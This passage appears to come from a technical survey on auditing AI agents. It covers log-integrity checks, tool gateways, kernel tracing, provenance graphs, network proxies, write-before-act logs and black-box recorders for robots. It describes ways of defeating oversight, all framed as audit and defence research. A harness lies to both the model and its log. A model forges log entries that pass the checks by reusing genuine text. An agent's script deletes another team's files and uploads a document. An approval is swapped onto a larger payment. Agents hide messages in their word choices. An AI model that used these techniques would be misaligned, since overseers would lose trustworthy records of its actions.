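For a harder test, the team altered 115 logs from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and checked each log on its own, as an auditor would have to. The two checks found 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. But with only the exceptions chosen beforehand, the second check flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms came from final tool outputs that the harness had never sent to the model. The team had made an exception for this in one log format and then extended it to two more. With all the exceptions, the checks flagged only one clean log, but the team had written some of the exceptions after reading these logs, so the lower figure gives little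 idea of how the checks would perform on new ones.

The runs with GPT-5.5 were a fairer test because the team fixed the rules and exceptions before the first run. The team made 84 runs with three harnesses. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the second check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The first check reported missing entries in 15 clean logs from SWE-agent, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped those tool calls. One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's final tool output, which an exception covered.

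The team later applied the same rules to the other two harnesses. The checks found 52 of 56 alterations, and the second check again flagged no clean log. The 52 include eight omissions in logs from opencode, one of the harnesses. The scoring program chosen beforehand counted only three of those eight because it could not read opencode's exported logs properly.

Together, these tests give no false alarms in 140 clean logs, but the true rate may still be above zero. If it were 2%, 140 independent logs would produce no false alarms about 6% of the time, and these logs may not be independent because they came from only 14 tasks. At a 2% rate, a company that checked 10,000 logs a day would have to investigate about 200 false alarms.

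When the team compared 199 clean logs with the outside record of a run on a different task, the second check flagged every one, so the rules were strict enough to flag mismatched logs.

The team also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exceptions and the outside records, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine passage from the same log succeeded, because the second check only looks for the text somewhere in the outside record. A harness could exploit this by repeating a true report that the tests had passed, even though a later change had broken them. A stricter version lets each recorded unit support only one log entry, with an exception for repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from cline, another of the harnesses.

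Keeping the outside record adds modest overhead for short coding tasks. The record needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks. The team's version used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program kept every version. The proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond per model call.

### When the harness also lies to the model

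A harness could defeat the comparison at the model boundary by sending the model the same false information that it writes in its log. The proxy would record that information too, so the two records would match. Dai and colleagues built this case with mini-SWE-agent. They added code that replaced a failed test's output with a passing result before the model or the log received it.

Checking the exit code revealed the lie. A failing test program normally returns a nonzero exit code, and the sandbox had recorded the real one. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to replace, and a check of the exit codes flagged all 11 and none of 14 honest runs.

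A model that read the outside record did worse than this simple check. In two runs, the false test results hid a bug that remained at the end. Sonnet 5 correctly reported both bugs as unfixed when it read only the log, but reported both as fixed when it also read the outside record. Two runs are very few, but giving a reader more records does not guarantee a better answer.

Exit codes can expose only false reports about whether a program succeeded. They would not expose a harness that hid the warning about another team's 12 files from both the model and the log, because the tool would return the same exit code with or without the warning.

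### The provider's copy as a check on the operator

The operator, who runs the sandbox, could rewrite the outside record. The model's provider may keep its own copy of each call, and the operator cannot change that copy. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Every copy matched the outside record exactly, and both checks gave the same results with the provider's copies as with the outside record.

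This safeguard depends on what the provider keeps. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, although all of these matched the log. An operator who runs a model on its own machines has no outside provider. The provider also records only model traffic, so an auditor cannot use its copies to detect that an operator deleted entries about files and processes.

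### What the outside record would show of the cleanup script

The method still cannot verify everything in the log. The second check does not cover prompts that the harness attributes to the user, because nothing outside the harness confirms them. A harness could therefore insert a false user instruction undetected, which would matter in a dispute over whether the cleanup agent exceeded its orders. The outside record contains only the exit code for a run's final tool output. The tests covered only short coding tasks with one operator.

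If the document agent had run in this sandbox, the first check would have reported that the text of cleanup.py was missing from the harness's log. The proxy would have a copy, because the model must have sent the text to the harness in a tool call. The auditor could then read the script and see its pattern for choosing files and its upload command.

The rest of the log would pass this check. The call "run cleanup.py" and the output "exit code 0" would match the proxy's copies, and the sandbox would have recorded the same exit code because the script did return zero.

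The 214 deletions should appear among the sandbox's file entries, but neither check would report them. The comparison leaves out file and process entries because a harness's log normally has nothing to match them with. To identify the other team's 12 files, an auditor would have to search the file entries for deletions and then find out who owned each file, perhaps from the file server.

The upload would probably have failed, because the strictest version of the sandbox allowed network connections only to the proxy. Many agents need wider access to do their work. If the company had allowed that access, the outside record would show that cleanup.py ran, but the design does not record what a program sends to other servers.

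## Recording what tools do to files, networks and services

An auditor has to look beyond Dai and colleagues' two boundaries, at the places where tools take effect, to account for both the cleanup script's deletions and its upload. A company can put a recorder in front of the tools, in the operating system, in the file system, on the network connection or at the service that receives a request.

For the cleanup case, suppose that the project folder is on the company's file server, which the agent's machine uses like an ordinary folder.

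### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a component that all actions of a certain kind must pass through, and it can record or refuse them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one for tool calls. Aegis patches the software library that a harness uses to communicate with a model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and suspends the agent until the gateway responds.

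The Aegis gateway extracts the text in each tool call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a second database command hidden inside a query. It then checks the call against the operator's policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. According to Nian and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Aegis paper, the record of each call contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Aegis signs each record and links it into a hash chain.

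On a local installation, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but Yuan and colleagues chose both the patterns and the attacks, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all six of them database queries with an "or" condition. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls an hour would set off two or three false alarms each hour.

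Writing the record is probably a very small part of the delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts a similar gateway inside the operating system and takes 0.73 microseconds for each hash-chained entry. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that a typical policy check takes less than a millisecond, though this figure comes from the company's own benchmarks.

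Yuan and colleagues note that Aegis does not cover calls made outside the patched library. If cleanup.py sends a request directly to a server, the gateway does not record it. The library also runs as part of the harness, so a modified harness could skip it.

Even a call that passes through the gateway can have effects that its arguments don't reveal. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a tool called validate_patch, which checks a proposed code change as advertised and then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its output look normal. Because a tool's description may omit side effects, *ToolGuardian* (2026) examines the tool's source code and test runs before admitting it. That might expose validate_patch, but it would not help with cleanup.py, which the agent wrote after the company had admitted the shell tool.

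### Tracing processes and files

Programs normally open and delete files, start other programs and connect to networks through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A tracer that records these calls can show what a script did even if the harness never logged the script's contents.

*AgentSight* traces agents on Linux with eBPF, a facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. It keeps a tree of all the processes that descend from the agent and records their system calls. It also attaches to the encryption and decryption functions that common libraries use for network traffic, so it can capture the agent's prompts and the model's replies as readable text.

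The AgentSight team ran Claude Code on each of three tasks, three times with the tracer and three times without it. Tracing increased the time from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds for studying a code repository, from 22.54 to 23.64 for writing code, and from 92.40 to 92.72 for compiling a project. The average increase was 2.9%. A model's response time varies from run to run, so three repetitions give only a rough figure, but the slowdown appears to be small.

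A tracer records only the system calls someone has chosen to trace. The paper's examples are opening a file, connecting to an address and starting a program. Linux uses a separate call to delete a file, so a tracer set up for only those three would miss all 214 deletions. A tracer also records only what happens on its own machine. If the script starts a job on another computer, the tracer records the connection but not what the job does there.

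Tracing adds more overhead without help from the kernel. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested a portable collector that samples the machine's activity at intervals. Its median overhead ranged from 62.3% to 408.8% across three workloads, and it could miss a process that started and finished between two samples.

A tracer that only records events cannot prevent a file from being deleted. When Joos and Pradel tested validate_patch against an earlier defense that monitors events, the defense detected the deletion but killed the process only after the file was gone. Their own system, AgentBouncer, pauses each system call until it decides whether to allow it. It uses fixed rules for common cases and a language model for the rest. Of 340 attacks, 338 succeeded against an unprotected agent and 36 succeeded against an agent with AgentBouncer. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to an ordinary task.

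### Snapshots and provenance graphs

A snapshot preserves the state of a file system at one moment. If the file server takes one every evening, an auditor can compare two of them and list the files that disappeared in between, with their owners and last saved contents. The company can also restore the other team's 12 files from the earlier snapshot. In many file systems, a snapshot takes up extra space only for the blocks that change afterwards, so the storage needed depends mostly on how much the files change and how long the company keeps old versions.

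Comparing two snapshots doesn't show who deleted a file or in what order things happened. It also misses anything that leaves no lasting difference. For example, a script could copy a document to a temporary file, upload the copy and then delete it, and the two snapshots would be identical.

A provenance graph records how processes and files affected one another. Its nodes are processes and files, and its edges are events such as "this process wrote that file". Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, build such a graph by marking the agent's process and letting the mark spread:

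- A process passes its mark to any process it starts.
- A marked process passes its mark to any file it writes.
- A marked file passes its mark to any process that reads it.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

Renaming a file does not remove its mark. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. The agent's application log ended before the second program became involved, but the graph connected that program to the agent. The connection appeared in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of Agent-Warden on two types of processor. Cui and colleagues designed the workload to produce this chain, so the result shows that the rules work as intended, but not how well they separate activities on a busy machine. Tracking increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

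The marks can spread too far, because the fourth rule marks a parent even if it never used its child's output. Cui and colleagues accept these false links to avoid losing real ones. Marks can also disappear, because the kernel keeps them in memory and loses them when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. In the published experiment, the late reader arrived tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Tracking would be harder if another agent read a note the next morning, because the marks would have to last longer.

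Agent-Warden tracks six operations: starting a process, loading a new program into it, ending it, and reading, writing and renaming files. It does not track deletions or network connections, so it would record that cleanup.py read a document, but not the deletions or the upload.

### A proxy as the only way out

A network proxy forwards requests to outside servers and can record the destination, the time and the amount of data. If the agent's machine has no other route to the internet, even scripts the harness doesn't know about have to use the proxy. The proxy can also refuse requests to destinations that are not on an approved list. In the cleanup case, it could block the upload and still record the attempt.

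Most web traffic is encrypted, so a basic proxy can record where a document went but not which document it was. The operator can configure the agent's machine to let the proxy decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This reveals the document's contents unless the script encrypted them before sending.

An agent can send unapproved content to an approved destination. OpenAI's agents used an internal package store as a message board, and an agent could put a company document in a public project on an approved code-hosting site. A proxy that records only destinations would log an ordinary visit.

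Controls on outgoing network traffic have attracted little research so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, places only one paper in this category. According to the survey, the rationale for these controls is that most of an agent's state-changing effects ultimately need an outbound request. That is plausible for an agent that works mainly with online services, but an agent can delete files on its own disk without any outside connection.

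### The receiving service's own log

The file server carries out each deletion itself, so its log does not depend on how the agent made the request. A typical entry contains the time, the account, the operation, the file and the result. Databases, email systems and payment services can keep similar logs, and many already do. Some record changes but not reads unless an administrator turns on more detailed logging.

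The account in a log entry is useful only if it identifies the agent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. If the document agent signs in with an employee's account, the file server records the employee. If ten agents share one account, the server records only that account, and the auditor can't tell from the entry which agent acted.

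Giving each agent its own credential solves most of this problem. Microsoft's gateway assigns each agent a cryptographic identity and uses it for every tool call. A company that does this has to issue and revoke many more credentials. It also has to keep agents from reading one another's, because a server can confirm which credential it received but not which process used it.

A service's log covers only that service. The file server's log could show that the document agent read a file, but not that the agent then sent it elsewhere. The log also records what the server did, which may not show whether company policy allowed the agent to read the file. A grant, which is permission the server itself issues for a stated action, would supply some of that information.

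### Writing the record before the effect

A recorder can lose an action if it fails at the wrong moment. If a payment tool sends money first and writes its log second, a crash between the two leaves a payment without an entry. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, reverses the order. An action goes through four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do, for example pay 4,000 euros to a stated account.
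2. A set of rules decides whether to allow it, using only facts already in the log. If the rules require an answer from a person or a checking program, that answer goes into the log too.
3. Janus saves the proposal, any answers and the decision in a signed, hash-chained log on disk.
4. Janus releases the action.

An auditor with the log and one public key can repeat every decision without running the model again. Arslan compared Janus with 14 other systems and found that several also describe holding each action until its log entry is safely on disk. He found no paper on those systems that combines this rule with a signed log from which an outsider can repeat every decision, and that tests the combination by killing the program that writes the log. Aegis, for instance, signs its log but does not hold actions until their entries are on disk.

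Arslan killed the software at 225 chosen points, and each time it resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. Switching to a backup machine was less reliable. In one drill, the backup had lost one of 40 entries the main machine had already confirmed. The median added delay was 5.39 milliseconds with one action at a time and 65.90 milliseconds with 256 at once, well over Arslan's target of 25 milliseconds.

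Recording each action before taking it guards against unrecorded actions, but the log can then include actions that were never completed. If Janus crashes just after recording that it is about to release a payment, the log alone does not show whether the payment went out. On restart, Janus sends the request again, and the receiving service may pay twice unless it recognizes the repeat.

To test Janus with a real model, Arslan invented 50 loan applications and set a lending limit of 5,000 euros. When the model's prompt stated the limit, the model approved nothing above it, and Janus made no difference. When only the policy contained the limit, the model approved six loans that were too large. An ordinary agent paid all six, while Janus refused them. Arslan notes that an ordinary agent with the same three-line check would also have refused them. Janus adds a record that an auditor can use to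 confirm each refusal.

The rules check only what the agent declares. One application requested 40,000 euros, but text hidden in it led the model to declare 4,000. When Arslan replaced the model's approval step with one that approved everything, Janus paid the 4,000, although the 40,000 requested was far over the limit.

While designing the experiment, Arslan also found that an agent could ask a person to approve a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while waiting, and use the approval for the larger sum. The audit accepted this because each entry was valid on its own. Arslan tied each approval to the exact proposal, then had to block five ways of bypassing the fix.

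Janus can hold an action only if the action goes through its proxy for MCP tools. In the loan experiment, the agent's program instead used a software library to ask for permission, then made the payment itself. If the program ignored a refusal, the Janus log would show the refusal, but the payment would appear only in the payment service's record.

### Actions that avoid the recorder

These recorders give a complete record only of actions that cannot bypass them. An Aegis log may contain every call that passed through the patched library, and a proxy log may contain every request that passed through the proxy. Zhao and colleagues' coverage corollary implies that neither log can be treated as a complete record of the agent's actions unless the other routes are closed.

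Keeping the necessary credentials away from the agent is one way to close the other routes. If only the gateway has the password to the payment service, a script that contacts the service directly will fail. Arslan describes a system, Proof of Execution, that assumes only the gateway has the credentials. The file server can similarly accept connections only from a machine with a tracer. The agent must also be unable to switch off the recorder, so Joos and Pradel run AgentBouncer in a separate container from the agent's tools.

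The operator also has to decide what happens when a recorder fails. Janus stops the action until it can write the entry. NovaFabric, another system in Arslan's comparison, lets the agent continue, under the rule that recording must never stall it. Continuing may be sensible for an agent that summarizes public documents, but if the agent makes payments or deletes files, its violations go unrecorded until the recorder is working again, and an attacker who can crash the recorder can choose when this happens.

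The table shows what each recorder can contribute to the five kinds of gap, assuming that the actions pass through it.

| Recorder | Effects of a logged call | Action outside the recorded path | Influence through shared files | Physical effect | Dropped or altered log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Only what the tool reports | Nothing | Reads and writes made by tool calls | The command | Calls it handled |
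| System-call tracing | Files, processes and connections | The same, on that machine | Reads and writes on that machine | Nothing beyond the command | Programs that really ran, and model traffic if it copies that |
| Snapshots | Lasting changes to files | Lasting changes, without their author | Changed files, but not their readers | Nothing | Conflicts with the state of the files |
| Provenance graph | Links between processes and files | Activity linked to the agent | The path from writer to reader | Nothing | Missing process and file events |
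| Network proxy | Outside connections | Outside connections | Exchanges through outside services | Commands sent through it | Model traffic |
| Service's own log | Changes on that service | Changes on that service | Reads and writes on that service | Commands it received | Conflicts with its own entries |

### The cleanup script at each recorder

Suppose the company had all six recorders running when the agent wrote and ran cleanup.py.

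| Recorder | The 12 wrong deletions | The upload |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The script's text, but not which files it matched | The upload command, but not whether it worked |
| System-call tracing | Process, path and time, if set to trace deletions | The connection and the document that the script opened |
| Snapshots | The missing files and their owners | Nothing |
| Provenance graph (Agent-Warden) | Nothing | The reading of the document |
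| Network proxy | Nothing | Destination, time and size, and the contents if it decrypts |
| File server's log | Path, time and the agent's credential | The reading of the document |

The file server's log is the best single record of the deletions because it lists all 214 under the agent's own credential, wherever the command came from. To identify the 12 that broke the rule, the auditor also needs to know who owned each file. The log may not include the owner in every entry, and the server can't look up the owner of a deleted file. The snapshot from the evening before includes the owners, so the auditor can find the 12 files by matching paths in the log to paths in the snapshot.

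The proxy's log is the best record of the upload, but it may not identify the document. The tracer's record of opened files can help, because a program on Linux can delete a file without opening it. If cleanup.py opened only one company document before connecting to the outside server, it probably uploaded that document. The auditor can compare the document's size in the snapshot with the amount of data the proxy recorded. If the proxy decrypted the upload and kept a fingerprint of the contents, comparing it with the document's fingerprint would show whether they are the same.

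The gateway could have acted before the script ran, because it would have received the full text when the agent wrote the file. One of Aegis's patterns matches data sent to an outside address and might have flagged the upload, but none of its published pattern categories covers files that belong to another team.

### From a system call to an intention

Even a complete list of system calls leaves out why the agent made them. Deleting an obsolete draft and deleting another team's budget produce the same kind of log entry. The *AgentSight* paper calls this a semantic gap. Application logs contain the instruction and the model's reasoning, system logs contain the effects, and an auditor needs both to judge whether the agent did what someone asked. Before AgentBouncer allows a system call, it gives its language model the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason, and asks whether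 the system call is necessary and safe.

To join the logs reliably, the system needs a correlation identifier, a label that links records of the same action across layers. Suppose the gateway labels the call "run cleanup.py" as C17. It records C17 with the number of the process that the call starts, and the tracer records every process that descends from that one. The proxy records which process opened each connection. The auditor can then follow C17 from the user's instruction to the upload. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so each log also needs the process's start time. The gateway should assign the label, because an agent that chose its own labels could attach an action to someone else's call.

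The file server's log often lacks the label C17 because an ordinary script does not add it to its requests. The company could issue a new credential for each session, which would at least let the auditor trace an entry to one session. Otherwise the auditor has to match entries by time, path and account.

*AgentSight* infers links between model replies and system calls from three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply also appears in the call. If a script waits a minute before deleting files, the deletions fall outside the time window. If it also builds the filenames from a pattern, they may not appear in the reply, which would leave only the process's descent from the agent as evidence.

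ExecWeave keeps reported tool calls separate from events observed on the machine, and marks every inferred link as inferred. It connects a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and leaves the link unknown if two fit. Wong and Chen chose these rules because they consider a wrong link potentially worse than a missing one. A wrong link can lead an auditor to blame one agent for another's action.

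ExecWeave can match a command to the wrong process even when it finds only one candidate. Suppose two agents both run a script called cleanup.py within the same second, and the collector misses one of the processes. The other is now the only candidate, and ExecWeave may connect it to both commands. Wong and Chen reproduced this kind of error in their tests. An auditor who sees only one candidate should therefore check whether the collector could have missed another.

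### Influence through shared files and other common state

Agents can influence one another through shared files, database entries, calendar events and other shared state, sometimes unintentionally. Nian and colleagues cite research in which agents serving several users through shared memory applied material meant for one user to another, with no attacker involved.

An auditor can use records of reads and writes to trace how text passed from one agent to another. Each record should contain who did the reading or writing, the time, and a fingerprint of the contents read or written. If the document agent writes a note at 18:02 and a second agent reads a version with the same fingerprint at 9:10 the next morning, the auditor knows that the second agent received exactly that text. Without fingerprints, the auditor could miss a change made to the note overnight and blame the wrong writer.

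When one agent leaves a note in a shared folder and a second agent reads it, the auditor can test whether the note changed what the second agent did. The auditor can look for the note's wording in that agent's later reasoning, or rerun the model several times with and without the note. If the note says to skip an approval step, and the agent skips it in 9 of 10 runs with the note and 1 of 10 without, the note probably influenced the agent. This is harder to test when the agent reads 300 files before acting, because any of them could have influenced it.

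A more basic limit is that recording a file doesn't reveal meaning hidden in it. Suppose two agents have agreed that a report with "however" in its first sentence means "skip the approval". The recorder can preserve every version of the report and prove who read it without revealing that instruction. If a text has 20 places where either of two words would do, the choices can carry 20 bits, enough to select one of 1,048,576 messages. An auditor who doesn't know the code cannot distinguish a chosen word from an accidental one. With enough examples, the auditor might notice that certain words tend to precede certain actions, but a single message provides almost no evidence.

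Restricting what messages can contain leaves less room for hidden meanings. The *Balkanization* survey describes a design that converts messages between agents into a fixed, structured format before delivering them. A form with four fields and three permitted values in each allows only 81 messages, compared with the million that the 20 word choices allow. The agents could still agree on a secret meaning for some of the 81. They would also be unable to tell each other anything the form's designer had not foreseen.

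### Volume, privacy and access

More recorders produce more data to store and read. *AgentSight* recorded 521 events in one short attack and merged them into 37. A team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events even after merging. The events themselves take little space. Arslan's log of 100 million events took 46 gibibytes, or about 490 bytes each, so 10,000 sessions of 521 events would need roughly 2.6 gigabytes. Saving the contents of files and network traffic takes far more space, and someone still has to read the results, as OpenAI's 50-petabyte review shows.

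A tracer can reduce the volume by discarding events at the source. *AgentSight* keeps only those from the agent's process and its descendants. But if an agent scheduled a script to run at midnight, the machine's scheduler would start it, so the script would not descend from the agent and the filter would drop its events. Agent-Warden's marks might still connect the script to the agent, because the agent wrote the script file and the midnight process has to read it.

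Wider recording also collects material irrelevant to the audit. A decrypting proxy may store passwords and medical details, and *AgentSight* copies whole prompts. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company may collect, keep and redact evidence. One compromise is to store a fingerprint instead of the contents, so that an auditor who already has a document can confirm that it was the one sent. Fingerprints protect short values poorly, because anyone with the fingerprint of a four-digit code can find the code by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

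Deleting records is also difficult, because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. Janus can encrypt a person's data under a separate key and destroy the key later, which leaves the chain intact and the data unreadable. Arslan has not built a way to remove expired records altogether. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Arslan notes that from 2 December 2027 this requirement will apply to systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

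Finally, an auditor may have no right to the best record. Installing a tracer usually takes administrator rights on the machine, which a company that rents an agent from a vendor doesn't have. Logs at an outside service belong to that service. In the cleanup case, logs on the server that received the document might show who downloaded it afterwards, but the server's owner may be unknown or have no reason to help. For services it uses regularly, the company can specify in the contract which events they record, how long they keep the logs and who may see them after an incident.

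## Recording physical actions

Records of tool calls, files and network traffic cannot show what happened to the crate that the warehouse agent's robot arm crushed. To find out what the arm did, an auditor needs measurements of the arm and the crate, and some reason to trust those measurements.

### From command to movement

A machine may accept a command but not carry it out. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a language model operate a sputtering machine, which coats surfaces with layers about a nanometer thick. Tools that changed the machine's state returned a response as soon as the control software accepted a request. If a safety interlock then blocked the action, the refusal appeared only in a separate event log. The software also accepted one form of command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the agent wrongly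 concluded that a power supply was on.

A command can also take effect late. When the agent aborted a run, the machine took about 30 seconds to shut down fully and become safe, but the tool replied long before then. An auditor who relied on the command's timestamp would place the stop about 30 seconds too early.

A machine can also carry out a command badly. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a microscope that scans a surface with a very fine metal tip. In one run, the agent sent three commands to move the tip 2,000 motor steps each. The mechanism had jammed, and by comparing images from before and after, the team found that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometers.

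Models often fail at tasks when they act through robotic hardware. In *ROSWORLD* (2026), five models each attempted 40 computer tasks. They completed 185 of the 200 through software, but only 49 with a robotic probe and 47 with robotic hands.

Machines also move without a command from the agent. In *AutoLab* (2026), a test platform for wireless networks, an agent gives a robot a destination, and the control system works out the turns, forward movements and corrections, which the agent's log may not include. A robot arm can move because someone pushes it, a brake slips or another program takes control. A commanded movement can also have side effects. In a simulated trial in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent moved an arm without checking every part of it, and the arm knocked a box away.

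For these reasons, Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, check whether a command's intended effect occurred before they assign responsibility for the outcome.

### One movement of a robot arm

Suppose the warehouse agent tells the arm to lower a crate by 40 cm onto a shelf. Each step can leave a record.

| Step | Possible record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the command | Message log | Whether the controller accepted it |
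| The controller checks the command and calculates a path | Acceptance or refusal, path, software version | Whether the motors followed the path |
| The motors draw current | Current over time | Whether the arm moved, since a blocked motor also draws current |
| The joints turn | Angles from encoders, sensors that measure rotation | Whether the gripper still held the crate |
| The crate meets the shelf | Force readings, camera footage | Damage that neither sensor could detect |

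The controller's record can be precise. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) describes a trace that records a model's proposed command, every rule that changed it, and the command the controller issued. An auditor recalculates the sequence from the recorded observation and settings, and uses the stored intermediate values only for comparison. A match shows that the controller issued the command its software should have produced, but not that the instrument followed it.

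The controller should also record the commands it refuses, or an auditor may find a command that produced no movement, with no explanation. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for X-ray research equipment, leaves protecting the hardware to controllers and safety systems that refuse unsafe commands from both people and language models.

Records from the later steps can correct an agent's account. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a robot hand that stopped short of a bowl and closed on air, which led the agent to conclude that the bowl was impossible to grasp. With a log of physical events, the agent learned that a surface had stopped the hand's descent, so it tried again from a clear direction and succeeded. Across the test tasks, such logs raised first-attempt success from at most 61.3% to 76.9%.

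For the crate, the encoders might show that the arm stopped after 34 cm, while the motor current and the force on the gripper rose sharply. These readings would suggest that the arm had pressed the crate against something. The readings and the video need a common clock, because if the controller's clock ran half a second ahead of the camera's, the crate would appear to break before it touched anything.

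### Recorders in cars and robots

Cars already carry recorders for this purpose, and researchers have proposed one for robots.

| Recorder | When it records | Main fields | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | When a crash passes a set threshold or an airbag or similar restraint deploys | Speed, braking and throttle, among others | 5 seconds before the crash at 2 readings a second, rising to 20 seconds at 10 |
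| Data storage system under UN Regulation No. 157 | When control changes or a listed safety event occurs | Event, reason, date, time and software version | Entries until the memory is full, then the newest replace the oldest |
| Ethical black box | Continuously | Sensor inputs, motor outputs, internal status and the AI's decisions | The most recent data |

*Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, phases in the longer recording for most manufacturers between September 2028 and September 2031. NHTSA's research had shown that five seconds was often too short to capture what drivers did before crashes at intersections.

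The recorder continuously updates a temporary memory and copies its contents to permanent storage when a crash triggers it. A longer recording needs more permanent memory, and more backup power to finish the copy if the crash cuts the main supply. Manufacturers and suppliers said this would require a costly redesign, while a safety group argued that it needed only minor software changes and a little extra memory. The recorder would also save nothing if an event didn't reach the trigger threshold, such as a robot arm gently crushing a light crate.

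*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h, without continuous driver input. Their data storage is meant to show how the system and the driver interacted. It records when the system switched on or off, when and why it asked the driver to take over, and any emergency maneuvers, detected collisions or severe failures.

Timestamps only need to be accurate to within one second, and at 130 km/h a car travels 36 meters in that time. But an investigator can also retrieve the last 30 seconds of entries together with the event data recorder's readings, and the times in both are counted back from the same trigger. The combined record can show that the system was steering and how fast the car was going, but it may not show why the system steered as it did. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations,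 the responsible UN working party agreed that the data could help settle liability but that this was not the data's main purpose.

Winfield and Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a device whose records would include the internal state of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that applies its ethical rules. Researchers still had to decide what data to record, how often to record them, how long to keep them and how to protect privacy. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) added the status of the robot's internet connection and the high-level decisions of its AI to the data to be recorded.

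Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore the exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated the accident using the black box's data and interviews with the wearer and witnesses.

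The draft standard allows the black box to be either a separate device or a software module. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes trust in aircraft flight recorders to the fact that parties other than the operator build and seal them and control how they are read. A software module on a computer that the robot's operator controls has neither protection, so its log would not be a record outside the operator's control.

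### Guarding against false readings

A recorder stores whatever reading it receives, true or false, so PeerReview's problem with the weather station remains. An auditor can use signatures, physical limits and independent sensors to find or prevent false readings.

If a sensor signs its own readings, the controller cannot alter them unnoticed. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for laboratory instruments, attaches a signature, units, calibration and uncertainty to each result. But a badly calibrated sensor will sign a wrong reading. Each sensor also needs a protected key, and someone has to register a new key whenever a sensor is replaced.

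Signing also takes time. PeerReview's signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request on 2007 hardware. At that speed, a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second couldn't keep up if it signed each one, because it has only one millisecond per reading. It could instead put its readings in a hash chain and sign the chain once a second, but a power failure could then leave up to a second of readings unsigned.

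Checks against physical limits need little or no new hardware. If a robot arm's top speed is 1 meter per second, a record that shows it moving 40 cm in a tenth of a second must be wrong. Someone has to work out the limits for different loads and allow for wear, because limits that are too tight produce false alarms and limits that are too loose catch very little. The checks also cannot expose a false reading that is physically possible, such as 40 cm in one second when the arm moved 34.

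An independent sensor can catch that error, but it is usually the most expensive option because it has to be bought, installed and calibrated. A camera also records the people who work nearby, and someone has to interpret the footage. *FailBench* (2026) tested whether models that process images and text could judge if a robot had succeeded. An informal inspection of their answers, which the paper does not treat as statistical evidence, suggested that the models mostly detected when a robot handled the wrong object but missed slipped grasps and grippers that closed on nothing.

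Sensors also fail, so the record should distinguish a failed sensor from one that detected nothing. UN rules for event data recorders, as published by the European Union, require the recorder to log the failure of a sensor that should have supplied a required field.

### When two of three sensors agree

Suppose two encoders measure that the arm lowered the crate by 40.0 and 40.1 cm, but a laser measures 34.2 cm. A majority vote would give a distance of about 40 cm.

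How far to trust the vote depends on why sensors go wrong. Assume, with invented numbers, that each sensor is wrong in 5% of movements, independently of the others, and that two wrong encoders happen to agree one time in ten. In 100,000 movements, the expected numbers are:

- Both encoders right, laser wrong: 100,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 4,513
- Both encoders wrong but in agreement, laser right: 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 24

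When the encoders agree with each other and disagree with the laser, they are therefore right about 99.5% of the time.

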